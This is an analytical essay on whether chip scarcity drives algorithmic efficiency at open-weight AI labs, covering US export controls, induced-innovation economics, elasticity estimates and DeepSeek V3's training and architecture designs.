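# Open and closed frontier AI: whether scarce compute drives innovation

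## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Building one takes skilled researchers, large amounts of data, and compute, which means either the computation used to train, test and run the model or the specialised chips that supply it. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. A large training run now needs more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

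A few AI companies, most of them American, have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and sell access to models that stay on their own servers. Others, many of them Chinese, have far fewer chips and publish their models for anyone to download. A common claim is that developers with few chips invent ways to use them efficiently because they have to, while the large closed laboratories get their results by spending more. If that is right, US limits on chip sales to China may speed up the progress they are meant to slow, and rules that identify dangerous models by the compute used to develop them may miss some.

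### Open-weight, open-source and closed

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input into output. Training sets the numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model is one whose weights users cannot download, so they can use it only through a service run by the developer or a licensed partner.

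"Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, a developer has to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that can't legally be shared but still has to describe them. Many well-known "open" models don't meet this definition. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* pointed out that Meta released its Llama models under a modified licence and gave no account of the underlying data.

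Publishing a model's weights is separate from publishing the methods used to build it. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public paper in 2017, and Google later built closed models with it. An open-weight lab can release a model without disclosing its data or its failed experiments. Anyone who claims that openness helps efficiency therefore needs to specify which kind of openness they mean.

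### What the compute pays for

The final training run produces the model that a developer releases. Before it, the developer runs experiments at various scales to test which ideas work, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. R&D compute includes all of this work and the final run. Inference compute is what the developer uses afterwards to answer users.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and another $2.7 billion on inference, the compute used to serve users.

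Much of the excitement about cheap Chinese models came from comparing one of these quantities with another. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. That figure covers only the last successful pretraining run, as Gregory Allen told the US House science committee in written testimony. Comparing it with an American company's whole R&D budget may show a gap of around ten to one even if neither company was more ingenious than the other.

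A compute-constrained lab is a developer with far fewer advanced chips than the leaders, and a compute-rich lab is one of those leaders. Either kind of lab can be open or closed. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers express an improvement in efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an older method's result with a quarter of the compute, the gain is four.

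### From R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, a technique OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier with its closed model o1. R1 came close to o1's performance at a small fraction of the price. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and on 27 January the NASDAQ index fell by more than 3 per cent.

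Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." On this reasoning, a company with almost unlimited compute feels little pressure to use it well. DeepSeek's engineers knew that they could not fill more buildings with the best chips, so they worked on training methods that needed fewer, and US export controls had thereby helped the industry they were supposed to hold back. Brookings made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and mentioned unconfirmed suggestions that the company had more compute than it disclosed. Even so, the evidence was thin. DeepSeek's technical paper documents efficient methods, but it does not show whether DeepSeek would have neglected efficiency if it had owned more chips, or whether American engineers with plenty of chips were neglecting it.

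John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made the point more cautiously. They wrote that constraints "likely catalysed some of these innovations", which leaves open the possibility that the rest had other causes.

Within a week, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), where they argued that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development everywhere. They wrote that algorithmic advances had halved the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months over the previous 12 years. At that rate, the compute needed would have halved 18 times, a reduction of about 262,000 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that training methods will keep improving, becoming two to six times more efficient each year to 2030.

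This trend gives a baseline that any claim of special ingenuity has to beat. RAND described V3 as a GPT-4-level model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 21 months later, and at one halving every eight months an ordinary developer would by then have needed about a sixth of the compute. A sixfold saving would have put DeepSeek on the trend. (The trend is an average over the whole field, though, so it may already contain some savings that scarcity prompted.)

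Lin and Heim also pointed out that even rich labs work within fixed budgets and produce small, cheap models of their own. They granted that a shortage may encourage work on efficiency, but argued that it also limits the experiments researchers need to find out which ideas work. Their weakest argument is that if less compute drove better innovation, startups would lead the field rather than companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. A startup could find better methods than Google and still trail Google because it lacks the chips to apply them at scale.

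The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup of about 300 people, released the open-weight model Kimi K3, which early assessments placed a little behind the best American models. Days earlier, the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* collected the reactions. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that good research judgement lets a small team build a frontier model with much less compute, though the team may still be unable to serve that model to users. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited a talented team and strong research with making up for much of the compute deficit. He also noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. If Moonshot did so, its deficit may have been smaller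 than it looked.

### Four claims in one

Somaia was talking about the cost of making a model, Patel about a gap partly closed, and Brookings about the direction of engineers' effort. People use the same slogan for all of these, so evidence for one tends to pass as evidence for the others. Four propositions need separate tests:

1. Redirection: a shortage of chips leads a lab to put more of its effort into saving compute than it otherwise would. The evidence to look for is a change in what labs work on after their supply of chips changes.
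2. Superiority: constrained labs find more efficiency methods than rich labs do, or better ones. Testing this means tracing who discovered the methods with the largest compute-equivalent gains.
3. Compensation: the savings make up for the missing chips. This shows up, if at all, in the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it, once the budgets on both sides are known.
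4. Openness: publishing weights or methods itself makes AI development more efficient, whatever the number of chips.

Some arithmetic shows how the first three differ. Suppose that a model's capability depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is the compute used and *A* is the efficiency of the lab's methods. Suppose also that the rich lab has ten times the compute of the constrained one. Redirection means only that the constrained lab's *A* grows faster than it would have with more chips, which could still be slower than the rich lab's *A* grows. Superiority means that the constrained lab's *A* grows faster than the rich lab's, and it overtakes the rich lab's if this lasts long enough and the constrained lab keeps its methods to itself. Compensation requires the constrained lab's *A* to be ten times as high as the rich lab's.

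Openness complicates this. Once a constrained lab publishes a method, the rich lab can adopt it. Both values of *A* then rise, and the constrained lab no longer has an efficiency advantage to offset the tenfold gap in compute. The field as a whole becomes more efficient, but the lab that developed the method is no closer to its rival.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up. The lab can invent methods faster than its rivals, copy theirs, or train on the outputs of their models, which is called distillation. Only invention could take it past the frontier, though copying and distillation could produce a good deal of compensation without superiority. The essay accepts something like redirection, in which a shortage pushes labs towards risky designs that a rich lab may avoid because its failed runs cost so much more.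 It doubts superiority because testing ideas takes compute and because OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Its answer on compensation is "probably not fully", based on what it calls "pretty limited evidence".

### US chip controls, October 2022 to mid-2026

Chinese labs are short of chips largely because of US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The size of the shortage and the kinds of chips affected have changed several times.

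In October 2022 the bureau restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training. The restrictions depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with that link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Denain and Wu note that the H800 kept the H100's peak arithmetic speed but had less bandwidth. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the chips used for that model were limited in how fast they could communicate but hardly in how fast they could do arithmetic.

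The bureau closed this route in October 2023. It replaced its interconnect speed test with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer computing cores but fast memory. RAND puts its computational performance at 6.7 times lower than the H100's, which makes it poor for training but useful for inference, which depends more on memory speed.

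In December 2024 the bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in AI chips. The following month the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips or computing through third countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. That spring it also required a licence for the H20, but by August it had approved sales again, with 15 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. China's internet regulator, meanwhile, raised security concerns about the chip.

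President Trump went further in loosening the controls on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. But on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The bureau addressed computing rented from data centres abroad separately, in a rule effective 19 November 2026, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced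 Computing* (2026).

These dates weaken DeepSeek as an example of what scarcity does. Besides its H800s, the company had bought a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and RAND suggests that its efficiency gains may have come from this early supply, which is the reverse of the Brookings explanation. The controls still constrained DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo the company's main constraint, and leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have said similar things, according to a Hudson Institute paper that argues for stricter controls.

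### Why the obvious comparison fails

The natural test, comparing how much open-weight and closed labs get out of each chip, is confounded because the two groups differ in several other ways. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) are leading open-weight developers, but they are also Chinese, subject to US chip controls, and following a frontier that American closed labs have mostly set. Epoch AI notes the overlap between Chinese and open labs.

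Following takes less compute than leading. Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the frontier can skip many of the experiments the leader had to run, because it can learn from publications, rumours, the behaviour of rival models, or simply the news that something is possible. By the time DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had demonstrated with o1 that long chains of reasoning improve results. A follower with unlimited chips would have saved compute in the same way.

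A lab's location also affects its incentive to save compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower salaries make it more worthwhile to have engineers spend a month saving compute, even for a lab that can buy all the chips it wants.

Scarcity may also cause openness. The Decoder reports that Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attributes part of the Chinese preference for open weights to a lack of chips for serving customers. A lab that can't serve its model widely has less to lose by letting others run it. Ball's employer competes with these labs, so his account deserves some suspicion, but the mechanism is plausible. If scarcity does have this effect, efficient methods and open weights would appear in the same labs even if neither contributed to the other.

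A few developers do not fit the pattern and are more useful as evidence than another comparison of DeepSeek with OpenAI. Meta, an American company, had abundant compute and released open-weight models throughout the Llama years. France's Mistral releases open weights and has modest compute, although it faces no embargo. The Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models with data and code. ByteDance is Chinese but keeps its strongest Doubao models closed.

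Companies that switch between open and closed releases are even more useful, because their nationality stays the same and their chip supply need not change much. Meta has moved away from open releases, and Alibaba showed signs of doing so in early 2026. Baidu did the opposite when it opened the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Even that switch is hard to interpret, because it came in the months after DeepSeek had published its methods, and any gain in efficiency could have come from reading them.

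## What economic theory predicts when compute is scarce

The idea that scarcity prompts invention is much older than computing. The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. H. J. Habakkuk later used this idea to explain why American industry, which was short of workers, mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century.

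Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, identifies a gap in Hicks's argument that expensive labour gives firms a reason to save labour. Expensive labour also shrinks the workforce that could use a new machine and the profits that would pay for it. In most standard models of economic growth, these losses outweigh the incentive to save labour, so a shortage of workers slows technological progress. The Brookings argument about DeepSeek overlooks the same kind of losses when chips, rather than workers, are scarce.

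### Price against market size

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates two forces that determine which input inventors try to improve. The price effect draws them towards the scarce input, because saving something expensive is worth more. The market-size effect draws them towards the abundant input, because an improvement applies to more of it.

Suppose a lab can work on making either its compute or its researchers 1 per cent more productive. The payoff from improving compute depends on the value of each chip to the lab multiplied by the number of chips it has. A shortage makes each chip more valuable but leaves the lab with fewer of them.

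The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, determines which effect is stronger. If compute becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to researchers and the lab responds by using 2 per cent less compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and the market-size effect is stronger, so a shortage of compute leads the lab to focus on getting more out of its researchers instead of saving compute. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements and the price effect is stronger, so the lab works harder on saving compute, as Hicks expected. The lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* add that the market-size effect will often be the stronger one.

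All of this concerns the direction of research, which Acemoglu warns implies almost nothing about the amount.

### A lab that loses three quarters of its compute

A standard formula shows both at once. Let *R* be a lab's research output, *K* the compute it uses for research, and *L* the work of its researchers. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to researchers, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. Then

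*R*ⁿ = *γK*ⁿ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ⁿ, where *n* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because *σ* stays the same however much of each input the lab has. As an example, suppose the two inputs have equal weight (*γ* = 0.5) and *K*, *L* and therefore *R* start at 1. The lab's compute then falls to a quarter of its starting level, but it keeps all its researchers.

With an elasticity of 2, *n* is one half, so the square root of *R* is the average of √0.25 and √1, which is 0.75, and *R* is about 0.56. With an elasticity of 0.5, *n* is −1, so 1/*R* is the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5, and *R* is 0.40. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, and *R* is 0.50. As the elasticity approaches zero, *R* falls toward 0.25, because researchers can do nothing without compute.

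| Elasticity | Research output (1 before the cut) | Value of a unit of compute relative to a researcher (1 before) | Reward for saving compute relative to raising researchers' productivity (1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 16 | 4 |
| Near 0 | 0.25 | Very large | Very large |

The last column is the previous column multiplied by a quarter, the share of compute that remains. In this example, a shortage pushes the lab towards saving compute only when the elasticity is below 1, and in those cases the lab also loses more than half its research output. Someone who looked only at the lab's publications would see many papers on efficiency and might conclude that the shortage had helped it.

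A lab can also respond to a shortage without inventing anything. It can assign more people to each experiment so that they design it carefully and waste fewer runs. The lab is then substituting labour for compute using methods it already knew, though to outsiders this may look much like ingenuity.

### When a shortage increases the total

In the example, a shortage doesn't lead the lab to do more work on efficiency in absolute terms, though such work may take up a larger share of a smaller total. Before the cut, a 1 per cent saving in compute raises research output by 0.5 per cent. After it, at an elasticity of 0.5, the same saving adds only 0.32 per cent of the original output, because the lab has so little compute left to apply it to. The gain is also smaller than before at every other elasticity.

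Smaller cuts can have the opposite effect. Acemoglu proves that a shortage encourages technological advances if better technology lowers the value of an extra unit of the scarce input, and discourages them if it raises that value. If doubling both compute and researchers doubles a lab's output, a compute shortage encourages methods that get more out of each unit of compute only when the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is smaller than the researchers' share of research spending.

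In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI guess that compute takes between 59 and 75 per cent of what leading labs spend on research, which leaves 25 to 41 per cent for researchers. So the elasticity would need to be below roughly 0.25 to 0.4, which is much stricter than the condition for redirection, an elasticity below 1.

Extra work on efficiency prompted by a compute shortage would not leave a lab better off. Suppose a lab loses chips and discovers a method that halves the compute it needs. It could have used the same method when it had all its chips. If the method was worth finding then, a lab making the best use of its resources would already have been looking for it. Otherwise, the shortage has pulled its engineers away from more valuable work. Acemoglu makes this point about the claim that environmental regulation raises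 productivity. A constraint on a single firm cannot increase its profits if the firm was already maximising them.

One of two ways to avoid this argument's conclusion is to deny that labs make the best use of what they have. Engineers at a rich lab may never get round to fixing wasteful code, so a shortage could force them to make improvements that were already worthwhile. Brookings' account of companies with almost unlimited compute seems to depend on this assumption.

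The other depends on methods spreading. When a lab bears the whole cost of finding a method but its rivals share the benefit, it does less of this work than would be best for the group. Acemoglu shows that an industry-wide shortage can then produce a genuine advance, provided the technology is of the right kind. Chinese open-weight labs fit this description fairly well, since they publish their methods and face the same chip controls. The theorem does not guarantee, however, that the advance will be large enough to make up for the missing chips.

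### Estimates from four AI labs

Much therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that until recently nobody had a usable estimate of it for AI research, and that inputs in other parts of the economy are often complements.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They studied whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, which depends on the same elasticity. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and the price of compute from cloud rental rates.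 They took wages from DeepMind's accounts and from OpenAI's accounts for its early years, and compiled the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

The method assumes that each lab buys the cheapest mix of compute and researchers for the research it wants to do. If so, the elasticity *σ* determines how the mix responds to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu regressed the logarithm of compute per researcher on the logarithm of the ratio of the wage to the price of compute. The slope, which estimates *σ*, was 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

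Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, defined as its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs, times a constant. They reason that researchers may learn little about a large model by testing a small one, so each useful experiment takes more compute as models grow. This version adds training compute to the regression, and the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

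The versions disagree because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computation became much cheaper, and labs bought so much more that computation's share of their costs rose, which is how buyers treat a substitute. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace.

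In the earlier example, an elasticity of 2.58 leaves the lab with about 58 per cent of its research output after the cut, and one near zero leaves it with 25 per cent, if it still aims at a final model of the same size. The first estimate also implies that a shortage should turn labs away from saving compute, while the second implies that it should turn them towards it. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes research runs and the frontier run more efficient by the same proportion, so it does not let a lab run more near-frontier experiments. The lab still gets a better model for the same money.

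Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true proportion was constant but not a third, the slope would be the same. But if the proportion changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly, because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression fits so closely.

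The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes, although the margin of error around 0.89 includes 1. Adding training compute to the regression also changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

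The data also provide limited evidence about scarcity, because DeepSeek is the only compute-constrained lab included and it contributes only 2023 and 2024. In addition, the method assumes that a lab can rent as much compute as it likes at the going rate, which export controls are meant to prevent.

The question was still open a year later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, list experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's role in research to future work.

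A constrained lab can soften the loss by training a smaller final model. If it cuts that run and its research compute by the same factor, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, but on smaller models. The risk is that its findings won't carry over to larger models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the Transformer as an example of a method whose gains are large at high compute and fairly small at low compute.

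### Rich labs have budgets too

Lin and Heim noted in their reply to Brookings that rich labs also work within fixed budgets. Taken further, this point becomes an objection to the idea that scarcity gives labs a special incentive to innovate. Every lab could use more compute than it has and spends up to its limit, so any saving lets it train a larger model or run more experiments.

OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, so a 1 per cent saving would have been worth $50 million. The same saving would be worth $5 million to a lab with a tenth of the budget. Ten researchers at $350,000 a year cost $3.5 million, so both labs should want a method that such a team could find in a year. If the method saved just 0.2 per cent, only the richer lab would recover the cost. This is the market-size effect again. Rich labs do pursue small savings. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google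 DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, an AI agent, to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

Money doesn't remove the limit either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the larger a lab's stock of compute, the longer the delays in expanding it. A lab could keep its training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the stock, but it may then run short of compute for experiments.

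The objection succeeds against the claim that rich labs have no reason to economise, but it is weaker against redirection, because a limit can constrain one lab more than another. A lab that can buy chips freely keeps buying until another chip is worth about what it costs. A lab under an embargo has to stop earlier, when another chip would still be worth far more to it than the market price, so the dollar figures above understate the value to that lab of saving compute. How far this offsets the rich lab's larger stock again depends on the elasticity.

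As Lin and Heim said, a shortage also limits the experiments a lab can run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes from this that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress.

### What would count as evidence

If scarcity redirects research, the H800's slower links should have led Chinese labs to work mainly on reducing communication between chips. If labs with plenty of chips made the same shift at the same time, the budget limits that every lab faces would explain it better than chip scarcity would.

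To measure how compute affects the amount of research, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets of random sizes and counting the useful methods they find. If researchers with a quarter of the compute found nearly as many as the rest, people could largely make up for missing chips. If they found about a quarter as many, the elasticity of substitution would be close to zero, and chip controls would slow invention almost in proportion to the compute they removed. Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether small-scale results hold up in large runs, because a lab with few chips has to rely on small-scale results.

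They also suggest checking whether most progress comes from labs with abundant compute. If it does, that would be evidence against the idea that constrained labs are better inventors. But labs with more compute also employ more researchers, so the comparison has to be per researcher.

The argument that a compute shortage can't benefit the lab that suffers it would fail if labs with plenty of compute regularly ignored compute-saving methods that were public, cheap to adopt and proven at their scale. If those labs adopted such methods within months, or were already using them, it would be hard to argue that abundance had made them careless.

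## DeepSeek's engineering, design by design

People who argue that scarcity drives invention usually cite DeepSeek, and the company has published enough detail to check the argument one design at a time. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), all of whom work at DeepSeek, specify in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the slower link was NVLink, which connects chips in the same server and which Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. They list no cut to the chip's memory or to the arithmetic that training relies on.

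Designs that reduce traffic over NVLink address a limit that the export controls created, while designs that save memory or arithmetic address limits that every owner of H100s also faced. Those shared limits may still matter more to a lab with few chips.

### Storing less about earlier tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it uses the earlier ones through a process called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then averages their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, the model saves them in the KV cache. The chip has to read this cache from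 memory for every token it generates, so with long texts it spends more time reading memory than calculating.

Multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache by storing only one short vector for each token and a small key recording the token's position. The model produces the short vector by multiplying the token's internal representation by a matrix, then uses other matrices to rebuild the keys and values for every head from it. Training adjusts all these matrices together, so the model learns to preserve the information its heads use.

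V3's cache takes 70,272 bytes per token, compared with 327,680 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 516,096 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that comes to 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama. Part of this sevenfold difference comes from V3 having 61 layers to Llama's 126, rather than from the new method. Per layer, Llama's cache is about 3.6 times as large as V3's.

Qwen and Llama were already using a shortcut from Google, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Noam Shazeer proposed the extreme version, a single set for all heads, in 2019, three years before the first chip controls. In 2023, a Google team published the compromise that Llama uses. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), both versions perform worse than full attention, while DeepSeek's method performs better with a far smaller cache. DeepSeek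 therefore improved on work that a compute-rich lab had begun. It introduced the method in its V2 model in May 2024, before US controls covered high-bandwidth memory. Any company that serves a chatbot to millions of people also wants a smaller cache, whether or not its chips are restricted.

### Using part of the model at a time

Each layer of a Transformer combines attention with a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, each token passes through all of this network. A mixture-of-experts model divides this network into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

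DeepSeek describes its version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A typical layer of V3 has 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. A small router scores how well each of the 256 suits the token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them.

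Routers tend to pick the same few experts, so the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual fix adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the original scores still determine how much each expert's output counts.

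The usual rule of thumb for training compute is six FLOP per parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6.0 × 10²⁵ on the same text, 18 times as much.

That ratio overstates the gain, because the two models would not be equally good. The dense model would apply all its parameters to every token and would almost certainly perform better. V3's compute-equivalent gain depends on the dense model that matches its performance with the least compute, which would have far fewer parameters. Counting FLOP also leaves out some of the sparse design's demands on hardware, since the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory and pass tokens between experts.

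Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with existing dense models. Including attention, V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per training token and Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448 billion, which supports their claim that mixture-of-experts models can match dense ones with an order of magnitude less computation. But a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same comparison takes 394 billion, only 1.6 times as much as V3. Finished models also differ in their data and post-training, so only controlled experiments can isolate what mixture of experts contributes.

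Mixture of experts, too, came from a lab with plenty of compute. Shazeer and others at Google used it to build very large language models in 2017, and Google's GShard system later spread the experts over many chips. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and added the shared expert and the new way of balancing them.

### Training in 8-bit numbers

Developers have usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But an 8-bit format can represent only 256 values, so it covers a narrow range.

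The standard solution is to rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits. A single unusually large value can push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescales small groups separately, so an outlier affects only its own group. Each group is 128 numbers for the signals passing through the network, and a 128-by-128 block for its weights.

A second problem was the chip's limited precision in addition. When an H800 adds up a long series of 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2 per cent. After every 128 products, its engineers therefore move the partial sum to another part of the chip that adds with 32 bits. They also keep the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. On two smaller models trained for about a trillion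 tokens, the error in predicting text stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit training.

The controls did not create this problem, because the low-precision running total affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100. Nvidia's own software also supported 8-bit training well before V3, and its next generation of chips, Blackwell, rescales small groups of numbers in hardware. Zhao and colleagues claim only that no large open-source model had used 8-bit training before, and a closed lab could have done so without disclosing it.

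### Working around slow links

DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer of V3 over 64 chips in eight servers. A token's data had to travel to the chips that held its experts, and the results had to travel back. Without optimization, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

DeepSeek's scheduling algorithm, DualPipe, keeps the chips computing during most of that time. Training alternates between a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another and cuts both into short stages. While one batch's data are in transit, the chip computes for the other. This requires two copies of the parameters, but the extra memory is modest because each chip holds only a few experts. DeepSeek also had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing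 units for handling data traffic.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. NVLink on the H800 delivers about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, while the card that links each chip to other servers delivers about 40. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to experts on at most four of the eight servers for each token. A token crosses the slower network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips. In the worst case, where a token's eight experts would otherwise be on eight different servers, this limit halves the traffic between servers.

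V3 also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each multiplication among several chips and requires them to exchange data constantly. Zhao and colleagues attribute this choice directly to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth, so it is clear evidence of redirection. DualPipe and the four-server limit are more ambiguous evidence because they mainly relieve the network *between* servers, which would have been the same bottleneck in an H100 cluster with the same network cards. The H100's faster NVLink would even have made keeping traffic inside each server more attractive.

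DualPipe also builds on earlier scheduling methods, including Zero Bubble, from Sea AI Lab in Singapore. DeepSeek added a schedule suited to the heavy traffic that a mixture-of-experts model creates.

DeepSeek continued this work after V3. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it reports dropping the four-server limit and merging communication and computation into a single program on the chip. Its engineers calculate that each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can hide the communication for 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of computation, and they advise chip makers not to add bandwidth beyond that point. A lab that started with deliberately slowed links had found a way to need less bandwidth, much as the redirection hypothesis predicts. But wasted chip time is expensive for a rich lab too, so it would also have a reason to do this work.

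### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its famous cost figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000.

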